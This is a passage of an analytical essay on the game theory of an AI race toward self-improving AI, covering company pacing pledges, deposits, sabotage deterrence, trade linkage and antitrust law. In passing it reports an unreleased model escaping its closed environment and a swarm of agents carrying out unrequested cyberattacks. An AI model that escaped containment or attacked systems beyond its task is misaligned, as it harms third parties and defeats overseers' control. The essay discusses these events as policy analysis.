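All of this restraint depends on how dangerous the rivals believe the step is, and their beliefs may differ. In the worked example, suppose one developer puts the chance of destruction at 40 percent and the other at 5 percent. The worried developer holds back until its chance of winning exceeds 0.36, but the other defects at about 0.21. When the chance of winning reaches 0.25, the worried developer's restraint no longer protects it, because its rival will take the step anyway. With several developers, restraint ends when the least worried one defects.

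People who take the danger seriously still disagree about it. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group had to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so much because people had different outcomes in mind, and that nobody yet understands the risks well. Companies and governments are unlikely to agree more easily, since they also have products to sell or rivals to beat.

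Leaders can also recognize the danger but give it little weight. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats each state as a single rational player, but acknowledges that an American party trying to keep the presidency may put the next election ahead of the country's long-term interest. The paper expresses hope that governments increasingly see the danger, citing the declaration on risks from advanced AI that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the network of AI safety institutes that eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024. But signing a declaration requires very little sacrifice, and neither event shows how much governments would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

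Still, restraint doesn't require everyone to be afraid. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firm that never stops is irrational, but a rational firm that considered the danger negligible would behave the same way. The trust thresholds can therefore represent how confident a worried developer must be that its rival is worried too. They were 9 percent and 38 percent in two cases, and more than 90 percent in Katzke and Futerman's example of the United States and China. Evidence that convinces both sides of the same danger could encourage restraint as much as better monitoring would.

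Fear of a race can also leave the more careful side unable to make a credible threat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a 36-month pause that the leader backs with a threat to restart if the other side breaks out. In one scenario, racing from the beginning carries an 80 percent risk, compared with 2.3 percent for a pause that lasts. The leader would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold, but only until month 10.4. If racing carries a 28 percent risk instead, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth less and the agreement can hold only for the first few days.

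Successful safety research can also renew the temptation to defect. In the worked example, a developer with a 25 percent chance of winning holds back only if it estimates the chance of destruction at 19 percent or more. If researchers use a pause to reduce that chance from 40 percent to 15 percent, the developer will defect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly predicts that in a longer game, pausing would be rational only until a little more safety became worth less than getting ahead of the rival. By then the step would be less likely to destroy everyone, but the loser would still face a winner that no longer needed its cooperation.

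## Conditional promises: the record of AI companies since 2018

Developers that fear the last step can hold back together only if each has reason to expect the others to do the same. AI companies have tried to give each other that reason in public, often through conditional promises of the form "we will hold back if they do". In game theory, such a promise announces a trigger strategy. A complete promise specifies what the company will refrain from doing, which conduct by a rival would end the arrangement, and how the company would then respond.

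The rival also has to decide whether to believe the promise. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can break without penalty. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, it changes nothing, because even a developer that plans to defect will promise restraint in the hope that its rival will hold back. Promises are more useful in a trust dilemma, where a developer that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat.

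Sacrifices are better evidence of a developer's commitment than statements are, but small sacrifices are still weak evidence. In the grim-trigger example, a developer with a discount factor of 0.9 gained 18 points in later rounds by keeping its rival's cooperation. A selfish developer would give up almost that much to look committed, so giving up a point or two would not distinguish a sincere developer from a selfish one.

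### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The oldest and most drastic promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI committed itself to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to individual agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

OpenAI's promise differs from tit for tat, which offers restraint in return for restraint. OpenAI promised to hold back when a rival was about to win, which is when, by the endgame argument, a self-interested company has the least reason to do so. Keeping such a promise makes sense only for a company that would rather lose to a careful rival than win by neglecting safety. OpenAI said it made the promise because it feared that the last stage of development would become a competition with no time for safety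 precautions.

But the promise is easy to avoid, because the charter names no outside judge to decide whether a rival is close enough to AGI, or careful enough, to deserve help. Clark's estimate of a better-than-even chance of self-improving AI by the end of 2028 is close to the charter's trigger, although it concerns a narrower event and a slightly longer period. OpenAI and Anthropic still compete, and nobody could prove that this breaks the promise.

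OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, but the new principles it published in April do not mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026). In them, OpenAI describes itself as a much larger force in the world than it used to be. It expects to revise the principles as it learns more, and promises to be open about when, how and why they change. Rivals would be unwise to rely on the 2018 pledge.

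### Commitments with a way out

Companies have made more recent promises in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangers that would make them delay a model. Anthropic's framework used to commit the company to delay models that could cause a catastrophe, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic loosened this commitment in early 2026. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes Axios as reporting that Anthropic will now hold back a dangerous model only while it believes it has "a significant lead". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained the change in an interview quoted by Futurism, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" and that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

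OpenAI had included a similar exception in its own policy in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The two conditions give rivals different incentives. OpenAI's condition depends on what a rival does, so a rival that keeps its safeguards gives OpenAI no excuse to drop its own. Anthropic's depends on who is ahead, so even a rival that develops its models carefully could release Anthropic from its commitment by catching up. The rival could be sure of Anthropic's restraint only by staying behind, much like the trailing state in Stafford and Trager's bargain, and few AI companies would accept that.

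A commitment that depends on a lead also lapses when the race is closest, which is when patent-race models predict that competitors will put in the most effort. Amodei has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the commitment would seldom apply.

### From Davos to the White House

While the written commitments became looser, people at AI companies voiced more support for slowing down. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a somewhat slower pace would be better but would require coordination. The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July, signed by Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among others. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for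 pacing, arguing that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not promise to slow down. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally.

Within weeks, OpenAI did pause its frontier training for a time. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18 that the company had done so, and had moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment in which it was running. By early September, Anthropic had also made temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, instead of ad hoc decisions.

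*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had proposed a more systematic scheme three years earlier. Under it, a developer whose model fails a set of safety tests pauses the related work, and the other developers hear about it and pause too. Nobody resumes until certain safety thresholds are met. The events of August and September loosely resembled this scheme, but the companies had no common rule about who should pause or for how long.

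*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's own appeals on September 9. Three days later, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the need to slow down. Progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI was contributing to its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. He wanted every leading company to behave as if the incident had happened to it.

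Amodei proposed three steps: access for outside evaluators roughly equal to that of employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments, including China's. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the evaluators would get desks, badges and laptops at Anthropic and could publish what they found. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within a day to do the same. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right." According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, did not.

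The companies had therefore matched each other on the easiest step, since evaluators do not slow anyone down. Evaluators still matter, because a conditional promise is of little use if a company cannot see whether the others are keeping theirs.

Going further raises a legal problem, because an agreement among competitors to hold back is ordinarily a cartel, and the trigger strategies that might sustain pacing are the same ones cartels use to keep prices high. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could legally discuss safety. Governments would not have to take part. Constantin notes that the European Union could not easily do the same, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and its only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. A waiver would let the companies talk, but it would not create a way to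 punish a company that broke an agreement.

Parekh writes that Washington at first called the pacing campaign a hoax. On September 29, however, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The commitments are voluntary, and Amodei has said they include steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Like the evaluators, these measures could expose a company that cheats on a speed limit, but only after someone sets one.

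### Fourteen days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, gave the first numbers, outlined a law for frontier developers, and listed what Anthropic was already doing without one. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities.

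Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic itself will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh notes that the company can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first large stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if its safety and security are still not good enough in January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety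 and security work, where dozens had already moved.

OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to commit to this.

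The proposal is incomplete as a conditional promise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. A rival could not tell what would count as defection or what punishment to expect. OpenAI did say that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

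| Promise or proposal | What the company would do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Stop competing and help a rival | The rival is careful and close to AGI |
| Anthropic's revised framework, early 2026 | Hold back a dangerous model | Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | Wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | None, but it is an experiment |
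| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Start the next pretraining run at least six weeks late | None |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Wait 60 to 90 days, or longer | The law binds every frontier developer |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, November 2026 | Keep superintelligence within agreed limits | AI developers agree on them |

Anthropic imposes the short delays on itself and would accept the long one if everyone had to. Neither of its unilateral measures depends on Anthropic having a lead, so in this respect it has gone further than its loosened framework requires.

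### How much time the measures buy

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström could hardly find words for how inadequate he considered the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay that point by 84 days. On the same assumption, the wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

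Häggström generously assumes that no progress happens during the waits. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a model in which research continues. In his model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months, assuming the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. A 14-day wait, if kept in force throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

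The six-week training delay gains much less time. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race, and it may be for the release date of Anthropic's next model. But the delay slows Anthropic's progress toward self-improving AI by only a tiny amount compared with a lead of a few months.

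Lifland welcomes the waiting periods and thinks even the short one is useful practice. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about the goal. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

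Häggström argues that Anthropic should stop regardless of what its rivals do, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delaying that outcome. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley uses rough odds to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If the company sees an 80 percent chance that things go well when it builds the technology quickly, but only 60 percent when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

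That conclusion assumes that stopping would not influence anyone else. Suppose the chance of a good outcome rises to 95 percent if everyone stops. If the rivals follow with probability s, stopping alone gives a good outcome with probability

0.95s + 0.6(1 − s),

which exceeds 0.8 when s is above about 57 percent. If Anthropic's own development were no safer than its rivals', any chance of being followed would be enough. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much safer Anthropic really is, which the company is badly placed to judge impartially, and partly on how rivals would react to a stop that no leading company has tried.

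Amodei hopes that rival companies will copy good practice without being threatened. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the policy. If he is right, the endgame argument is wrong to assume that only fear of retaliation sustains restraint. But he concedes that this "race to the top" works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for capability as well as the race to the top. The recruiting advantage may also shrink as self-improving AI approaches, since a company whose AI systems do the research will have less need of recruits.

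### Why calls for restraint grew

If cooperation were unraveling, one would expect restraint to have weakened as self-improving AI came closer. Parts of the record fit that prediction. Anthropic loosened its framework in the same year that its executives began to describe self-improvement as imminent, and OpenAI omitted its promise to step aside from its new principles. But since August, both companies have paused or delayed some training, and their leaders have asked for much more restraint than before. At least four explanations are possible.

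The simplest explanation is shared danger. Rivals may prefer pacing once the hazard is high enough, as predicted by models in which a disaster would hurt every developer. The timing supports this, because OpenAI paused after one of its models escaped, before Amodei had published his plan or any rival had promised to match it. But a company with a serious security failure might have had to stop and repair it anyway, even if it feared only further embarrassment.

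The calls may also be empty, since an executive gives up very little by signing a statement that asks the government for tools or by endorsing limits that have no numbers in them. This explains the vagueness of OpenAI's proposal better than it explains Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 staff. Even the training delay may be less significant than it seems. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

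The companies also had commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei first called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that makes everyone move at the same speed benefits the leader. OpenAI had a different reason to welcome a pause. In September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Altman acknowledged that the shift toward safety would have a cost but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Investors do not seem to have minded Anthropic's delay, since its shares were up about 8 percent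 in early trading on the day of the announcement, though a single day's price can move for many reasons.

A leader's self-interest does not explain why competitors such as Musk agreed so quickly, unless they expected nothing to come of it. The public record also fits poorly with a wish for legal protection. Companies that wanted protection would favor a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and limits their liability. Amodei argues that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from being sued. He does ask for an antitrust waiver, but only to cover the discussions.

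The remaining explanation, that developers want enforceable rules, fits the numbers best. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that would defect if left to itself still prefers a rule that binds both sides, because it gets 3 under the rule and 1 without it. Such a developer would do little alone and ask for a lot from the law, which fits the figures of 14 days for voluntary action and 60 to 90 for law. This explanation also removes much of the conflict between the record and the theory. In the worked example, a developer needed more confidence that restraint would last as its chance of winning the prize grew. Developers who notice that voluntary restraint is getting harder to sustain have good reason to call more loudly for compulsory restraint. Growing calls for rules are therefore compatible with the endgame argument and may even result from the problem it describes.

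### Conduct that would tell them apart

The motives probably mix, within companies and even within one executive, but they predict different behavior in situations that could soon arise.

| Situation | Shared danger | Cheap talk | Commercial advantage | Wish for binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival catches up while the company's safety work is unfinished | Keeps delaying | Resumes quietly | Resumes | Resumes and presses harder for a law |
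| Congress considers a compulsory wait with inspections | Supports it | Praises the goal and weakens the text | Supports it if the terms favor the company | Supports it even at the cost of a lead |
| Research shows that the step is much safer than feared | Speeds up | Talks about something else | Speeds up if it is behind | Speeds up only as far as the rules allow |

Anthropic's January deadline will provide early evidence. If the company extends its delay because its safety work is unfinished, while OpenAI releases stronger models, commercial advantage and cheap talk will become less convincing explanations. If it ends the delay on schedule, outsiders will need to know whether it met its own standard, and only people inside the company can tell them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. In November it reported that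 AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, which is the kind of progress that matters most here.

The 14-day wait is another test. Anthropic loses little progress by waiting while each new model is only somewhat better at research than the one before. If a new model could do a year's research in a month, leaving it idle for 14 days would lose almost half a year of progress, and Anthropic would have to decide whether the experiment was over. Afterimage, who also commented on StanislavKrym's post, does not expect Amodei to fake a pause now, because he would lose trust for very little gain, but makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence.

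## What could restore a stake in the future

In the last few months before the step, a company that expects to win has little use for its reputation. To restrain it, somebody has to change what it gains or loses by defecting. In the worked example, a developer holds back as long as

5 + 0.9 × [prize × q + 10 × (1 − q)] ≤ 30,

where q is its chance of winning the prize, 10 is the value of an open race if the attempt fails, and 30 is the value of lasting restraint. A measure can therefore shrink the prize, lower the chance of winning it in one attempt, add a penalty for trying, or make continued cooperation worth more than 30. Some measures stop working once somebody has taken the step, because the winner can then ignore whoever was meant to apply them.

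### A smaller prize

Halving the prize from 100 points to 50 raises the highest q at which restraint holds from about 0.20 to 0.44. The developers could agree that the winner will share its gains, or set a penalty that the winner can't escape.

Sharing the winnings makes defeat less frightening. If one of two equal rivals is sure to win soon, and the winner gets 100 points and the loser −80, the race is worth 10 to each on average. If the winner then gives the loser 50 points, the winner ends up with 50 and the loser with −30. The race is still worth 10 on average, but fear of coming second gives a developer less reason to defect.

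However, the payment falls due when the winner no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Fearon's states faced the same problem when one of them was about to gain the far side of a mountain range. A developer that thinks it has an even chance of avoiding a 50-point payment values the prize at 75, which raises the threshold only to 0.27. If it is sure it will never have to pay, the agreement does not change the threshold.

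In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), Delaney finds it hard to imagine the United States making a commitment, before it gains a decisive advantage, that would still bind it afterward. The United States could build the promise into its AI, with rules that forbid its models to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to create an AI without the same safeguard. Outsiders would then not have to enforce the promise once the United States had the advantage. But China would need to check that the models follow the rules and that no unrestricted copy exists, and Delaney suspects the United States would be reluctant to restrict itself this much.

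Dominance may also be worth less than a country seeking it expects. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that makes victory almost certain from one that also spares the winner almost all losses. A country with only the first could still lose trade by confronting its rival, and could lose cities if some of the rival's nuclear weapons survived. Delaney thinks an attempt to disable a whole arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. A state is unlikely to fire them over lost exports, so they would be of little use for punishing the step itself. But even after the step, they would limit what the winner could take by force.

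### Smaller steps

Rivals who can't trust each other with one large exchange can sometimes manage many small ones. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two people who each promise a large donation to charity on condition that the other gives too. Whoever gives second is tempted to keep the money. If they divide the donations into small installments, each can test the other's good faith by risking only a small sum, and anyone who cheats loses the rest of the exchange. This gives both people a stake in the future that a single exchange would not.

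AI developers could try to divide the step into smaller ones. In the worked example, restraint breaks above a 20 percent chance of winning the prize, so a single attempt with a 25 percent chance is enough to break it. Two attempts with a 12.5 percent chance each are both below the threshold, so a developer tempted by the first has to consider how its rival will respond before the second. Amodei's proposed waiting periods and Altman and Brockman's proposed capability limits could both divide the step this way.

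But the rival has to be able to respond between the two attempts. If a developer makes both before its rival reacts, its combined chance of winning is 1 − 0.875², or about 23 percent, which is high enough that it defects. A waiting period doesn't prevent this by itself, because a developer that intends to defect will skip the wait. The division helps only if rivals notice the violation in time to respond, or if a physical limit, such as a shortage of chips, keeps the developer from making both attempts at once.

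Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study players who can never take back cooperation once they have given it. Disarmament is one of their examples, since a state that destroys complex weapons may find them hard to rebuild. AI developers could do something similar by scrapping chips. Neither side can then reverse its cooperation, even to punish the other, so the only punishment left is to refuse further steps. The players therefore cannot move to full cooperation at once, because they would have nothing left to withhold.

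In one of their numerical examples, full cooperation is a level of 1 and the players have a discount factor of 0.8. The best path they can sustain starts at 0.40, rises to 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59, and approaches 0.80 without reaching it. Near full cooperation, another small step by both sides brings them almost no gain, but each side would still do noticeably better by skipping its own step, so the prospect of more steps is too weak to keep them moving. In another version, each step brings the same gain until cooperation is complete. Players above a critical level of patience then come ever closer to full cooperation, while those below it don't cooperate at all.

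Scrapping chips is more useful than a promise because it also directly lowers a developer's chance of winning the prize. But in the model, restraint is what can't be reversed, whereas with self-improving AI it would be defection. A winner that no longer cares what its rival does won't mind if the rival refuses to restrain itself further.

A known final installment also brings back unraveling, because Schelling's donors have no later payment to protect once they reach it. Lockwood and Thomas's players avoid this only because another increase always follows. For the donors, the problem is minor if the last payment is small enough, since a person might well give up one dollar to keep a promise. But the last small step toward self-improving AI could be worth almost the entire prize. If the first nine of ten steps bring no lasting advantage and the tenth brings all of it, dividing the process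 into steps only moves the temptation to the last one.

### Something to forfeit

A developer could deposit money or other assets with an outsider and lose them if it defects. Suppose the outsider takes the deposit as soon as the developer begins to defect, whether or not it goes on to win, and that tying up the assets costs nothing. To deter a developer whose chance of winning is q, the deposit must then be worth at least 14 + 81q − 30 points.

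However, a winner might be able to take its deposit back by force or by pressuring the country that holds it. It would then lose the deposit only if its attempt failed.

| Chance of winning the prize | Deposit needed if the loss is final | Deposit needed if a winner can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.25 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 24.5 | 49 |
| 80% | 48.8 | 244 |
| 100% | 65 | No deposit is large enough |

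The first row is encouraging because a developer that earns 3 points per round from restraint would have to deposit less than a round and a half of that income. By the time success is certain, it would take a permanent loss of almost 22 rounds of income to deter the developer, and a loss the winner can reverse wouldn't deter it at all.

Deposits are therefore most useful early, when the temptation is small and the outsider is still stronger than the depositor. The choice of asset also matters, because a company that expects its AI to run most of the economy may not care much about losing a few billion dollars. It would probably care more about losing its chips, at least until it had won, and a court can seize chips in a data center without the company's help.

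### Threats to disable a project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrent that acts before any state has won the AI race. They argue that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if it believes the project is about to give the rival overwhelming power. If every leading state can do this to every other, none can expect to win the race alone. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

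MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only to a limited extent. A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, but MAIM works by preemption, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The rival disables the project before it succeeds, so the rival doesn't need a way to hurt the winner afterward. In the worked example, sabotage lowers q, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If that chance would otherwise be 25 percent, the developer holds back if it expects sabotage to stop at least 21 percent of would-be successes. The required share rises to about 60 percent if the chance of success would otherwise be 50 percent, and to 80 percent if success would otherwise be certain.

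Sabotage is feasible at present because large data centers are hard to hide or bury. Delaney lists possible attacks from mildest to most extreme, starting with cyberattacks on training runs and hired criminals who cut cables, and going on to missile strikes and even nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that destroy electronics across a continent. A state that starts with mild attacks can show how seriously it takes a project while there is still time to negotiate. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to add inspections and shared means of shutting projects down, so that deterrence depends less on spying and guesswork.

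According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a state, because it loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, and so may as well try. In the worked example, a developer whose attempt is sure to fail gets 14 points, compared with 30 from lasting restraint, so it has something to lose by trying. But the objection holds for a state that expects no benefit from its rival's restraint. That state would compare 14 with 14, and even a tiny chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile. Threats of sabotage therefore work best alongside an agreement that both sides value, and poorly as a substitute for one.

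Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats help even against a state determined to race. Hardening its data centers would take money and time, and continuing through repeated warnings would reveal its intentions to everyone. They expect self-improvement to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to intervene. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. If he is right, a state may not become certain that it must act until it is too late to do so.

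States would then want to act earlier, on weaker evidence, which makes war more likely. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state may attack too soon because it has misjudged its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race toward superintelligence creates this danger, with or without MAIM. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks races are safe, but it doesn't show that encouraging states to prepare for sabotage makes war less likely.

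Threats to disable a rival's AI project are harder to use when the rival advances in small steps. Delaney points out that no clear moment separates ordinary AI research from a dangerous project, so a state could enlarge its training runs slightly each time and never give its rival an obvious reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have never defined precisely which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. But everyone would notice such an attack, whereas rivals would see no sign of a secret gain in research efficiency.

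Delaney puts a 70 percent chance on China expecting to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent for the whole sequence. The figures are personal judgments about governments that have never faced such a decision, but they show that Delaney, though sympathetic to the logic, thinks the mechanism will probably not work.

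The threat also creates risks before anyone uses it, because a state has to leave its projects open to attack for its rivals to feel safe. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore avoid the highest level of computer security and build data centers far from cities, where sabotage would kill fewer people. Weak security also lets thieves copy the models. Companies can't lawfully make the same threat, because hacking a competitor's training run is a crime.

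### More to lose elsewhere

Rivals usually deal with each other over more than one thing. The United States and China also trade, and AI companies may share suppliers, investors and customers. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied firms that compete in several markets and can answer cheating in one with retaliation in all of them. Linking markets this way helps firms cooperate when the threat of punishment is stronger than necessary in one market and too weak in another. It doesn't help if the markets and firms are identical, because a firm that expects retaliation everywhere will cheat everywhere if it cheats at all, so the extra temptation cancels the extra punishment.

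Suppose two developers are also trade partners, with the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs in trade. Cooperation in both areas is worth 60 in total. A developer that defects in AI will defect in trade too, because it expects to lose the other's cooperation in both. Whether it gains by defecting depends on how winning in AI would affect its position in trade.

| What the winner gains in trade | Highest q at which restraint holds |
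|---|---|
| Nothing, so it still suffers the rival's retaliation | 0.40 |
| Protection from retaliation | 0.32 |
| A second prize as large as the first | 0.20 |
| Trade is not linked to AI | 0.20 |

Linking trade to AI doubles the threshold if the winner still depends on trade after self-improving AI arrives, but it adds nothing if the winner comes to dominate trade as well, which is another form of the irrelevance result. AI restraint is therefore best linked to things that better AI would replace slowly or not at all. Access to a foreign market is a weak link if the winner can outproduce everyone. Military security may be a stronger link if each side could still badly hurt the other.

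Trade ties can become more valuable over time. Chisik (1998) models countries that gradually lower their tariffs. As their industries specialize and invest in capacity suited to a particular trading partner, breaking with that partner would cost them more, so they can sustain lower tariffs than they could at the start. Rivals who want such ties to restrain them when self-improving AI is near would need to start building them years earlier. But these ties would restrain the winner much less once AI and robots could quickly build replacement factories at home.

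Linking AI restraint to trade also makes mistakes more harmful. Under a grim trigger that covers both areas, one misread signal about a training run would end trade as well as AI restraint.

### Institutions that outlast their leaders

A leader who will soon leave office may not care about future cooperation even if the country or company still needs it. In *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986), the economist Jacques Crémer showed how an organization that continues indefinitely can keep its members cooperating, even though each eventually leaves, when they retire at different times. Members about to retire have no reason to make an effort, but younger colleagues do, because others will cooperate with them later only if they do their share now.

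AI developers could use the same principle by giving directors or safety officials staggered terms, and by letting rivals deal with a permanent body instead of one chief executive. Suppose that each round there is a 20 percent chance that a leader leaves, the rival's trust is lost, and an open race begins. Restraint is then worth only about 17 points instead of 30, and a developer will defect once its chance of winning the prize exceeds 4 percent. If an institution preserves that trust when the leader changes, the threshold returns to 20 percent.

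A lasting institution can't do much more than that, because it would also enjoy a lasting prize, and even perfect patience raised the threshold only to 22 percent. An institution that could also veto a dangerous training run would be more useful, as long as its members wouldn't share in the prize. Directors who hold a lot of company stock don't meet that condition.

### Law and treaty

A law can restrain companies without relying on their goodwill toward each other. A government can fine a company for defecting. It can also lower q by inspecting the company's data centers and stopping an attempt to defect.

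Private contracts are a poor substitute because they may break American antitrust law. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts condemn some agreements between competitors without considering whether they had a good reason. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause looks like one. A company that pauses on its own faces little legal risk. But the provisions that would make a joint pause hold, such as binding commitments, notification, compliance checks and penalties, also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

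Companies could each sign a separate contract with a common auditor, who would test models and trigger pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend under antitrust law but still risky, because one company's failed test would hold back another company's products. Arguing that the pause protects the public might not help, since the Supreme Court once rejected professional engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. If Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring by doing so.

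A statute works after the step only if the government is still stronger than the winner. The government probably would be stronger than a single company, which would still depend on electricity, buildings and staff within the government's reach. But it may not want to punish a company that had just won, because it would be fining the country's most valuable asset, perhaps with a foreign rival close behind. A company that expects its government to make an exception will be less deterred by the penalty before the step.

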